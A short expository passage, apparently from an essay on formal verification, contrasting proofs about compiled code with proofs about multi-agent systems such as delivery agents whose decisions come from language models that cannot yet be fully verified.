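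Verifying compiled code has two advantages over verifying a system of several agents. Compiled code already describes precisely what the program does, so nobody has to invent a model of it. Many security requirements are also the same for almost every program, for example that it never reads outside the memory it has reserved. For two delivery agents from different companies, someone must find out what each agent sees, can do and wants. Someone must also decide whether "the agents avoid a collision" means that they never collide, that each can prevent a collision alone, or that they do not collide if both act rationally. Proving the third claim does not prove the first, and a result proved from a wrong model may not hold for the real agents, however long the proof is.

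Proofs that are easier to produce can still make parts of a multi-agent model more reliable. If a proof shows that the software never sends a file without approval, the engineer no longer has to assume that part of the protocol. Khan's control programs do the same for shared memory. The engineer must still make assumptions about the other company's agent, because its code may be secret and no current method can fully verify the language model that makes its decisions.
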